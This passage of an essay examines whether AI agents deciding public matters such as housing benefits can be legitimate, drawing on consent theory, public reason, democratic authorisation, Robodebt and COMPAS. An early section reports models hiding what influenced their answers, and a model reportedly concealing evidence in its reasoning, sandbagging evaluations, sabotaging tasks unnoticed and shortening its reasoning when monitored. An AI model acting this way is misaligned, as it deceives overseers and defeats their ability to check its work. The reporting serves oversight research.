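| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
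| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, as none of its 819 answers contained any of the words, though its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Young attributes this to training, which rewards correct answers and puts no pressure on models to report what influenced them. He doesn't think the omission is necessarily deliberate deception.

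The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. In *Lie to Me*, AI judges that read the reasoning rated only 53.9% of the cases involving a professor's opinion as faithful. The word search found a mention of the professor or his authority in nearly 98% of such cases. Young allows that the two methods may measure different things. A model's reasoning can mention the professor without stating that his opinion determined the answer. Likewise, a letter could mention the sister's transfers in passing without stating that they determined the decision.

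The influence may also act before any reasoning appears. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models weigh sources, with written reasoning switched on and off. Methodological language swayed four models, but they treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones. Reasoning neither caused nor corrected this flaw. If a housing agent trusts a bank's record over a claimant's letter because the record sounds official, the agent's reasoning may never mention this.

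These experiments show that an agent's own account is not enough to establish the reason for a decision. The city should check the account against the log, and rerun the case without the fact in question to see whether the result changes. The experiments don't measure how many of a city's letters would give false reasons, because none of them used benefit files and planted hints are designed to mislead.

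### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Unfaithful reasoning can still help catch misconduct, since it may reveal that a model is planning something harmful. On 3 September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that catching misconduct this way had become harder with its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating evidence. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

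OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors. It also reported no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and said that in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But Infobae reports that in one evaluation Astra shortened its reasoning as soon as it was told that someone was monitoring it.

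The trend seems likely to continue. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026) concluded from research at OpenAI that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The researchers used two measures, which they call imperfect: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Outside experts also worry about a design that Astra reportedly uses, in which the model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), they are less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until no human can read a model's reasoning at all.

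A housing agent has no instructions to evade anyone, so OpenAI's results don't suggest that it would deceive claimants. But the city may replace the agent's model every year, and if its explanations depend on the model's reasoning being readable, an upgrade could make them worse without anyone intending it.

### Officials who rationalise

Human officials give unreliable reasons too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. A caseworker may likewise refuse a claimant because of her manner at the interview and sincerely believe that her bank statements were the reason.

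An agent is easier to check than a caseworker in one respect, because a city that has kept its records can run the agent a thousand times with the claimant's name, neighbourhood or family transfers changed. A caseworker can't forget the interview and decide again. But a tribunal can question her about her reasons, and a colleague may not share her prejudice, whereas one agent can repeat the same hidden influence in every case in the city. The comparison with officials therefore doesn't excuse unfaithful reasons, though it does suggest that cities should test agents more thoroughly than they can test people.

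### Pamuk's case for justifying the whole system

Better counterfactuals and surrogates would not answer Pamuk's objection, which is about how explanations affect the balance of power. She accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want. But she argues that it also gives the state more power over them, because they have to take the advice on authority, without seeing the reasons behind it or whether another route would have suited them better. If the stakes are high, they have little choice but to comply.

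Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that sets out what parents must do to keep their child. The demands might include being punctual for appointments, but also having mental health treatment or moving house. Human caseworkers make such demands too, but she thinks the algorithmic version is worse because parents have nobody to argue with and the advice may make no intuitive sense. Each parent who complies also makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. And counterfactual explanations imply that the individual is at fault, because they don't address whether the rule should be different.

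Transparency replaces dependence on the state with dependence on experts. Pamuk argues that it gives the public too much technical detail and too little help interpreting it. Officials often don't understand their own systems, so the private company that built the tool is often the one explaining it. Her example of openness that didn't lead to democratic control is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment in Pennsylvania. The county shared data and methods and invited outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black families and poor families, but no public forum took up the dispute.

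In her view, citizens need a justification, which defends a decision by some standard, and not just an explanation of how it came about. She lists five things that officials could justify. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and revoking their visas. About 1,400 revocations were reported in the first month and a half. The government showed students no evidence and did not say what part AI played in the decisions.

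| What officials could justify | A question about "Catch and Revoke" |
|---|---|
| The decision in an individual case | Why did this student's posts count as support for terrorism? |
| The decision rule or algorithm | Why do certain phrases weigh so heavily? |
| What the system optimises | How does it trade off wrongly revoked visas against missed sympathisers? |
| How, and how well, developers trained it | What definitions and examples of "pro-Hamas" speech did they use? |
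| Its effects on society | Does it affect some nationalities more than others, or suppress dissent? |

Pamuk wants officials to focus on defending the system's aims, training and effects, which she calls a system-level justification. Students would learn from a counterfactual explanation only which phrases to delete, and this would chill speech even further. A list of heavily weighted phrases might include verses from the Quran, but the public still couldn't tell whether the tool linked them to terrorism automatically or only in certain contexts. Knowing the system's aims and error rates would let people argue about them politically.

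Pamuk's best evidence is from Britain, where the government used an algorithm (not a machine-learning one) to assign A-level grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. This explanation let the public trace the unfairness to particular choices, and two senior officials lost their posts. Pamuk notes that the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it would have passed Lazar's proposed procedural tests.

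The case also shows that individual information matters more than her argument suggests. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, so they knew something had gone wrong before officials explained the system. Claimants who know only that their payments have stopped have nothing to compare the decision with.

### Reasons for her own case

A person refused benefits can't learn from a statement of the city's aims why her own payment stopped. She needs to know this to challenge or appeal the decision, as Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*.

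Pamuk's objections don't rule out explaining a decision by the fact and rule behind it. She shows that counterfactual explanations leave people dependent, but they don't justify the individual decision, and such a justification is the first item on her own list. A claimant who is told "We counted 400 euros a month from your sister as income, under this rule" can dispute the fact or the rule without having to take anyone's advice on trust. Pamuk also accepts that existing legal standards suit systems that simply apply existing law to individual cases. An agent that compares wages with a fixed limit is close to being such a system.

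Her argument is stronger where the agent makes new policy. If it treats regular help from relatives as income in 10,000 cases, it has in effect written a rule that burdens people whose families are poor but generous. One claimant might win her appeal by proving that the money was a loan, but the rule would still apply to everyone else. The city would have to say whether it intended the rule only if it had to defend the whole system.

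System-level justifications work through voters, protests and public hearings. This is a weakness in cases like "Catch and Revoke", because foreign students cannot vote and may fear losing their visas if they protest. Like the people SyRI flagged, a student also has to see the evidence against her before she can correct a mistake.

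## Whether affected people consent, or could reasonably accept

A claimant who knows why the city stopped her housing benefit may still object that she never agreed to let an AI agent decide. To answer her, some philosophers who base legitimacy on assent would look for an agreement she actually made, while others would ask only whether she could reasonably object to the arrangement.

### From a promise to a rule nobody could reject

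In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can place them under a government. He thought that people who consent expressly, by an explicit promise or agreement, become permanent members of a society. But few people make such a promise, so Locke also accepted tacit consent, which people give by what they do. He thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws, though only for as long as they keep the land or stay.

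By this standard, a claimant would consent to the housing agent by accepting her first payment. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country shows consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice, and that most believe they owe allegiance by birth. He added that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language cannot really leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. He thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. He considered consent the best foundation for government where it exists, but thought it very seldom does.

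A. John Simmons set out stricter conditions for consent by silence in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). If a chairman tells the board that he is moving the next meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the silent members have consented. Their silence counts because they knew he was asking, had time to object, could do so easily and wouldn't have suffered badly for it. People who merely go on living in a country usually haven't been invited to object in this way.

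Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) note in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* that it could be a sufficient condition of legitimacy or only a necessary one. If it is only necessary, a city that uses an AI agent to decide claims needs something more, such as a law, even if every claimant would have welcomed the agent. Ronald Dworkin doubted that hypothetical agreements bind anyone. If I would have sold you my painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned what it was worth, a court can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. A claimant's hypothetical agreement may show that the terms were good for her, but then the good terms justify the arrangement and her consent adds nothing.

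Reasonable acceptability depends less than consent does on what any particular person would choose. Under Rawls's principle of legitimacy, political power is justified when its use accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Reasonable citizens propose only rules that they would accept themselves, and recognise that thoughtful people disagree about morality and religion. For example, a benefits claimant would be objecting unreasonably if she wanted an income limit to apply to every family but her own.

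T. M. Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), covers right and wrong in general rather than political power. An act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether the claimant can reasonably reject a principle depends on how her objection compares with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. Scanlon compares these people one at a time, so small benefits to a million taxpayers can't be added together to outweigh one family's eviction.

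Jürgen Habermas held in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it as participants in rational discourse. He didn't think a philosopher or an official could work out the answer alone, so his test requires real public debate. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as an obstacle to public decisions by AI, because AI systems cannot take part in the public discourse through which a community shapes its values. This objection seems weak when officials wrote the rules. If they set an income limit, for example, they can defend it in public whether or not the agent can. The objection is more convincing when the agent itself decides that money someone receives from a sister each month counts as income, because perhaps nobody has ever argued for that rule.

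The forms of assent require different amounts of knowledge.

| Form of assent | What the city would have to show | What the claimant would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | She said or signed that she agreed | That an agent will decide, and what it may do to her |
| Tacit consent | She accepted the arrangement when she could have refused | That her conduct counts as agreement, and how to refuse |
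| Hypothetical consent | She would have agreed if asked | Nothing, though the city must imagine her well informed |
| Reasonable acceptability (Rawls, Scanlon) | She could not reasonably reject the constitution or principle behind the decision | Nothing about her own case |
| Agreement in discourse (Habermas) | Everyone affected could agree in open debate | Enough to take part in the debate |

So a city could meet the standard of hypothetical consent, or Scanlon's test, without telling claimants anything. Anyone who relies on these weaker forms of assent needs a separate argument for publicity, such as Lazar's.

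### Acceptance that the power itself produced

Bernard Williams distrusted theories that begin with ideal citizens. In an essay published in 2005, after his death, he wrote that a state must justify its power to each person it claims to rule. The justification has to make sense to those people as something other than domination, and what makes sense to them depends partly on their history. He added what he called the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count in favour of a coercive power if that power produced the acceptance.

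Suppose the city's agent tries 20 versions of its refusal letter and picks the one that leads to the fewest appeals. Appeals fall by half, and the city reports that claimants now accept its decisions. On Williams's principle, this acceptance is not evidence of legitimacy, because it was produced by the same system it is supposed to justify.

The principle would be too broad if it excluded every belief that a state has influenced, since most people learned to respect the law at a state school. Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Someone who realized that she had learned to respect courts at school might go on respecting them, but a claimant who found out how the city had chosen the wording of her letter might well appeal.

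### Consent to the two agents

Timcke applies the older idea of consent directly to AI agents. He lists the consent of the governed, equality before the law and sufficient justification among the conditions of legitimate power, and writes that without comprehension "there can be no informed consent".

Requiring people to understand how an agent works before they can consent to it would be too demanding. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, as long as she knows the main risks and the alternatives. Similarly, a claimant might consent to the housing agent if she knew that it could stop her payment without an official's involvement, which records it could open and how often it made mistakes. But an agent chooses its own steps, so she may sign a form that lets the city "check her financial records" when nobody, including the city, knows which records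 the agent will open or what it will infer from them.

Stone and Mittelstadt test consent more systematically. It must be informed, and they think this may require knowledge of the data behind a system and its likely results, as well as its technical workings. It must also be voluntary, which takes reasonable alternatives. They describe three ways in which people lack them:

- Only one provider exists, and it uses an automated system.
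- Every provider in the sector uses one.
- Some providers don't, but people can't practically reach them, like a parent whose nearest school without algorithmic admissions is too far away.

Only the city provides its housing benefit, so a claimant who refuses to deal with the agent loses her rent money. She is much like Hume's passenger. The city could change this by letting her choose a caseworker instead. Choosing the agent would come close to real consent if both routes led to the same benefit in about the same time. It wouldn't if the agent replied in two days and the caseworker in four months, because she has to pay rent every month.

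The landlord's agent can sometimes meet the standard. Suppose one landlord's advertisement explains that an agent will read applications and may reject them without a person looking at them, while the owners of similar flats nearby read applications themselves. An applicant who still applies resembles Hume's well-informed foreigner. If the advertisement doesn't mention the agent, she hasn't consented, since she can't consent to something she doesn't know about. She also hasn't consented if most landlords in the city use the same agent, even if she ticks a box on every form.

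Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people with little money have the fewest alternatives, so if consent is the standard, they will be under illegitimate power more often than anyone else. In their 2024 preprint, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes systems. In the abstract of the published version (2025), they say that consent can legitimate some automated decision systems but faces serious difficulties. Under either conclusion, consent would not legitimate automated housing decisions.

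Better forms also cannot solve the problem that the agent affects people who never signed one. It read and classified the sister's transfers, but she had no contract with the city. Neither did the claimant's children or her landlord. Even Locke denied that a father's promise could bind his children. People's choices often affect others who didn't agree to them, and most of these choices need no special permission. But the claimant's signature can waive only her own objections, so the city needs some other justification for what its agent does to everyone else.

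### Binns's proposal

Reuben Binns looks for a way to justify automated decisions in public reason, the idea that rules must be justifiable by principles all reasonable people share. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* begins with a bank whose automated system refuses someone a loan. The bank owes the applicant a justification, and may face a sanction if she finds it inadequate. It could cite the past success of machine learning, the science behind its psychometric test or, in a more fanciful example, divine providence. She might reject any of these. Accountability would become a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but if the applicant's always did, one sceptic could block an accurate and fair system.

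Binns proposes that the bank must be able to account for its system by standards, for both facts and values, that all reasonable people could accept. For example, being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it, and reasonable people may disagree about whether an insurer can rely on such a correlation.

The standard restricts both the people who use an algorithm and the people who object to it. Suppose landlords used to turn away tenants of one religion, and a rental agency trains its scoring system on their past decisions. The landlords couldn't have defended that bias with public reasons, and the agency can't defend it by pointing out that a computer now applies it. If the agency removes the bias, an applicant whom landlords had favoured for his religion can't justifiably complain about losing his advantage. Calling an algorithm biased often amounts to demanding that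 someone fix it or compensate its victims, and *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) argues that such demands need public justification too.

Binns considers the objection that such justification is redundant, because the laws governing these systems should already have met the test of public reason. He replies that legislators can't foresee how a system will develop, and that having to justify it makes its owner spell out the system's goals and limits. This reply applies well to agents, because a harmless-sounding instruction like "reduce improper payments" could lead an agent to stop paying people with irregular wages if that is the quickest way to carry it out.

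He is less definite about private bodies. He writes that governments may face stricter standards, but that companies often have to give publicly acceptable reasons too, whereas nobody has to justify their choice of romantic partner this way. A landlord choosing a lodger for her spare room is in a fairly similar position to someone choosing a partner, while a firm whose agent screens thousands of applicants is much more like a government.

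### Ten thousand claims and two thresholds

Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons will often fail to settle how a system should work. Rawls wanted public reasons for constitutional essentials because he thought citizens shared enough to reach answers about them. He accepted that most political questions are not of that kind. Designers of a decision system must settle detailed questions, such as how many mistakes of each sort to allow. Reasonable people will disagree about these, so Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that the answers must rest partly on private reasons, which others may reasonably reject.

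An invented example shows how much remains unresolved. A city has 10,000 housing claims, 500 improper and 9,500 honest. Its AI agent gives each claim a risk score and stops payment on every claim that scores above a threshold. The city can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims stopped | 450 | 300 |
| Improper claims missed | 50 | 200 |
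| Honest claims stopped | 950 | 190 |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 390 |
| Improper share of all stopped claims | 32% | 61% |

The higher threshold leads to far fewer mistakes, but that settles the matter only if both kinds are equally bad. The lower threshold stops 150 more improper claims and 760 more honest ones. If *v* is the value of stopping an improper claim and *c* the harm of stopping an honest one, the lower threshold is better only when

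150*v* > 760*c*,

or when *v* is more than about five times *c*. Suppose an improper claim costs the city 7,200 euros a year. The lower threshold then saves an extra 1.08 million euros, or about 1,420 euros for each additional honest household that loses its payment. One resident thinks it outrageous to risk a family's home for 1,420 euros. Another replies that the money would support 150 families on the waiting list for a year.

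Neither resident has appealed to religion or any private doctrine. The security of people's homes and help for those in need are both public reasons, but the residents weigh them differently. So Stone and Mittelstadt's objection still holds in a slightly different form. The city has shared reasons, but they support both choices.

Scanlon's test narrows the disagreement somewhat. If the savings went to the city's 500,000 taxpayers, each would gain about two euros a year, and no taxpayer's complaint about losing two euros could outweigh a family's complaint about losing its home. If the savings went to families on the waiting list, the two sides' complaints would be much closer in strength.

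It also matters whether one compares the complaints before or after the agent runs. Beforehand, an honest claimant has on average a 1 in 10 chance of losing her payment under the lower threshold and a 1 in 50 chance under the higher. Afterwards, a family whose payment was wrongly stopped has lost just as much under either. Philosophers disagree about which comparison Scanlon's theory should use. Looking only at the losses afterwards would seem to rule out any system that ever makes a serious mistake, including caseworkers, so the chances beforehand have to count for something. But some claimants face a much higher chance than the average. For a cleaner whose hours change every week, it might be 1 in 3, which would make her complaint stronger.

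A better reason to reject the lower threshold is that the city would be cutting off people who, by its own estimates, are probably entitled to the money. Of those who would lose their payments under this threshold, 68% are honest, and so are 84% of the 910 people whose payments the city would stop only under it. Courts commonly decide civil disputes on the balance of probabilities, so someone who alleges a debt has to show that it more likely exists than not. A claimant can reasonably reject a threshold that falls short of that standard, especially when the city could use it to pick out files for a closer look before stopping any payments.

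A defender of the lower threshold could answer that claimants should have to prove they qualify, as many benefit systems require when people apply. But asking for proof is different from stopping a payment because of a score. If the agent first asked the claimant about the transfers and gave her time to answer, most of the 950 honest households might keep their benefit, and the lower threshold would be much easier to accept.

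The higher threshold passes this test, at least on average, but so would a stricter one under which 80% of the stopped claims were improper. No principle that all reasonable people share seems to determine which of the two the city should choose. Public reasons can therefore rule out some thresholds without showing which one is best.

Someone has to set the threshold in a scoring program, so people can discuss it. An AI agent that reads each file and decides whether a claim looks improper may have no such threshold. Nobody may have chosen how it trades off flagging proper claims against missing improper ones, and the city can discover this only by checking a sample of the agent's decisions. Until it does, nobody knows what claimants would be accepting.

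### A fair procedure and society's basic structure

People who disagree about the threshold might still accept a fair way of choosing it. According to *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Philip Pettit thinks citizens should have equal access to influence over government, and should be able to regard decisions that go against them as "just tough luck". Fabienne Peter gives procedure a more limited role. She thinks that if we can establish what ought to be done, a decision's legitimacy depends on whether it reflects that. Legitimacy depends on how fairly the decision settles the conflict between citizens' valid claims only when we can't establish what ought to be done.

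Peter's view fits the thresholds well. The city can establish that it shouldn't cut people off when they are probably eligible, so a fair vote for the lower threshold wouldn't make cutting them off legitimate. A fair procedure could settle the choice between 61% and 80%, because the city can't establish which is right. Rubel, Castro and Pham think Peter is on the right track, but they doubt that combining the two conditions is enough to resolve the most contentious cases.

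Pettit's test also depends on how mistakes are distributed, which an average hides. A claimant whose claim the agent wrongly stops could put it down to bad luck if mistakes were more or less random and she had the same say as everyone else. But if the agent mostly stops claims from people with irregular wages, the mistake in the cleaner's case was predictable. And if a software company chose the threshold, neither she nor anyone else in the city had a say. Whether a council's approval could give her a say is a question about democratic authorisation, which Stone and Mittelstadt prefer to both consent and public reason.

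Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions to their objection. A group with similar beliefs, such as the members of a profession, may share enough reasons to settle detailed questions about a system that only they use. The second exception draws on Iason Gabriel's 2022 argument that some technological systems have become part of the basic structure of society, the major institutions that shape people's rights and opportunities. Rawls designed public reason for questions about that structure, so Stone and Mittelstadt think public reasons will be complete enough for such questions.

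An agent that screens applicants for most of a city's flats might be part of the basic structure, and so might one that decides who receives housing benefit, but a single landlord's agent is not. Even for the larger agents, Gabriel's argument does less to answer the objection than Stone and Mittelstadt suggest. It explains why the people who run these agents owe everyone a public justification, and it may also give them a principle, such as favouring the worst off. The city would still have to decide whether the worst off are the honest claimants who lose their payments or the families on the waiting list, and the importance of the institution doesn't make the question of where to set the threshold any less detailed.

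### AI proxies for citizens

Few claimants have time to attend a meeting about thresholds. Some researchers have therefore asked whether AI agents could deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans. In each task, the participants helped to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy, and each of them tried three ways of doing it:

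- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Proxy:** an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, the proxy 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a questionnaire about procedural fairness, the difference between direct discussion and the proxy was not statistically significant. Participants generally agreed that their proxies had represented them accurately, though one felt that their proxy "was steamrolled".

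These ratings of satisfaction and fairness measure perceived legitimacy. Participants did not debate with other people, and when asked to compare a proxy with a discussion among people, they were evenly split. None of them stood to lose a home because of the budget decision.

Whether a proxy can supply assent depends on the kind of assent. A claimant could give express consent through a representative, as people do when they grant a power of attorney, but she would have to authorise the representative knowingly, and an interview about her opinions doesn't do that. If the proxy predicts what she would say, its prediction is evidence of hypothetical consent, which has the weakness Dworkin identified. Habermas's test requires that she herself could agree as a participant. Participants in the experiment changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion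 and by 13.9 when a proxy did, which suggests that people reconsider their views somewhat more when they take part.

Proxies may also have unequal influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further deliberations among agents that represented simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers, or if it spoke later. The underlying model also mattered. A claimant who told her proxy to be polite would therefore have less say than a neighbour who told his to be stubborn, which conflicts with Pettit's requirement of equal influence. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. The researchers recommend using proxies to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

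Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give a more basic reason against letting such systems make binding decisions. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure people use to find it. Polls, platforms that look for statements opponents agree on, and summaries by language models all involve design choices that affect the result. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Revel and Pénigaud would instead use AI summaries to help a public examine its own views and find common ground. They warn against misuses such as justifying political outcomes after the fact.

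Williams's principle applies to that misuse. If the city chose the proxies, wrote their instructions and then cited their agreement in support of its housing agent, it would have manufactured the acceptance it needed. It could get that agreement without rigging the discussion. In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated deliberations, in which agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, every group agreed by the earliest point at which the discussion could end. The researchers switched to dividing budgets because they wanted a task that produced real disagreement.

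Proxies seem more useful for finding objections. A reason to reject the lower threshold is equally good whether a claimant, an official or a machine raises it. The city could have agents interview 200 people with irregular wages, argue against the proposed threshold on their behalf and publish those arguments for officials to answer. The city would learn something important if one proxy pointed out that most of the people who lost their payments would be honest, but very little if all 200 proxies accepted the threshold.

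## Who authorises an AI agent to decide

Residents who can't agree on where to set a threshold may still be able to vote on who sets it. A public authorises someone when it gives them the right to exercise power over it, usually through elections, statutes and appointments. Lazar thinks authorisation works much like consent, since both make permissible something that would otherwise wrong people. But authorisation is collective, goes through institutions, and binds even those who voted against it. A claimant can't end the city's authority over her benefit by refusing to sign a form, and the city doesn't need her landlord's signature.

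Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that good results don't make authorisation unnecessary. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking has overstepped, even if the employer would have requested the same furniture a week later. Slater imagines Landru, an AI that designs better laws than politicians do and follows public opinion closely, and citizens who vote in a referendum to let it make all policy. They have given it general authorisation, as an employer might let an assistant make purchases without asking, but Slater thinks the community still loses autonomy because it no longer makes its own decisions. He would let an AI draft policies if the community understood each one well enough to authorise it, perhaps by a vote. A city can't vote on each of 10,000 housing claims, so it would have to authorise the rules a housing agent applies.

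### Equal influence over who rules

It isn't obvious why a vote should make power over people acceptable, especially to those who lose the vote. Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff answer that the main objection to power is that it places some people above others. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that a decision doesn't subordinate some citizens to others if all had an equal opportunity to influence it. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), compares citizens to friends. Two friends who disagree about a holiday shouldn't let one of them decide because she is richer. If they settle it by a procedure that favours neither, and one then ignores the result, she puts herself above the other.

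People also have equal influence when nobody has any, so a coin toss would satisfy that requirement, and so would an AI agent that no one could steer. In practice, though, somebody chooses the agent, writes its instructions and can switch it off. Lazar also thinks it important that people govern themselves, and people ruled by a coin toss wouldn't, even though they would be equals.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider democratic authorisation more promising than consent or public reason because it can work even when people's disagreements can't be resolved. They define equal influence as each person having the same capacity to affect the outcome, and defend it against the charge that it is unattainable.

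Millions of people can't vote on every decision system, but the representatives they elect seem to have far more influence than voters do. Following Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt propose making representatives answerable to voters. Candidates would have to publish clear policies that would bind them if elected. Voters would need enough information to judge them and some way to contest what the winners do. Legislatures and regulators in many countries already come close to this.

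Voters and legislators also lack technical knowledge, so giving them control could lead to worse decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that anyone would adopt a scheme that made power legitimate but decisions worse. They point to how insurance is regulated. A parliament decides who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but it doesn't set anyone's premium. Legislators could likewise set the limits for a decision system and leave experts to work out how to comply.

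Stone and Mittelstadt rely on Viehoff's view that legitimacy comes in degrees. A process that falls far enough short of equal influence confers none, but an imperfect one can confer some. Without this view, the greater influence of rich people in every democracy might mean that no democracy can authorise anything. Stone and Mittelstadt don't say where the cut-off is, and a housing agent is a hard case for them because the people it affects most are among those with the least political influence.

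The insurance comparison also works less well for agents than for insurers because it assumes that a legislature can separate policy from technical detail beforehand. A threshold for stopping payments involves both, and an agent may decide questions that no legislator foresaw. The legislature could partly address this by setting acceptable error rates itself and requiring the agent to refer unforeseen questions to an official.

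### From the legislature to the agency

The city's right to use an AI agent for housing claims depends on a chain of delegation in which nobody can pass on more power than they received. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a law giving a public agency the power to decide claims. The agency buys software from a developer and uses it to decide those claims.

The chain of authorisation from voters to an AI agent can fail at the start if voters never have a chance to consider whether to use one. Few candidates campaign on software for housing benefit, and a council may approve an agent as one line in an IT budget. That approval still has some value, since voters authorise most administration in equally general terms, but it is weak evidence that the public chose to let an agent stop people's housing benefit.

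The Australian Robodebt scheme failed at the next link, between parliament and the government. The scheme began in 2015 and compared a person's yearly income in tax office records with the income she had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If she couldn't explain a difference, the system often spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported none.

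Australian social security law based payments on people's actual income in each fortnight, and it did not allow the government to raise a debt on average income alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme started. The proposal still went to Cabinet without the warning that it needed new legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on income averaging was not valid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

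Lazar, writing before the commission reported, describes averaging as a rule that had been "deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s", but the commission objected that it conflicted with legislation. An elected government had approved Robodebt, and a statute already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. This general democratic backing could not authorise a rule that parliament's own law excluded. The arithmetic was also simple, so the scheme's lack of authority had nothing to do with machine learning.

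### From the agency to the developer

American courts that use COMPAS, a program that gives judges risk scores, have acted within the law. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that these courts have still transferred some of the state's power over detention to Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, without any process that made the company's share of that power legitimate.

A 2016 ProPublica investigation showed how much was at stake in Northpointe's choices. Reporters examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where judges used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. Among those who did not reoffend in the next two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores were fair because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend,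 whatever their race.

Both sides could be right. Researchers, including Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that an imperfect program generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. Her proof rests on an identity:

wrongly flagged share = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The result is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly flags. If 50% of people reoffend in one invented group and 30% in another, and *v* and *s* are 60% for both, the program wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders in the first group and 17% in the second. Those two figures could be equal only if *v* or *s* differed between the groups.

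When people's liberty depends on it, someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. In Broward County, the company that sold the program made that decision. Lazar's comparison with consent suggests that the county didn't authorise the company's choice just by buying the program and being free to stop using it, because people can't knowingly agree to a choice they don't know anyone has made. This objection would have been much weaker if the county had compared the two kinds of fairness, explained its preference in public and written it into the contract.

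### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister at his party's congress on 11 September 2025. According to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), he said that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make procurement completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government had given no details of how humans would oversee the system.

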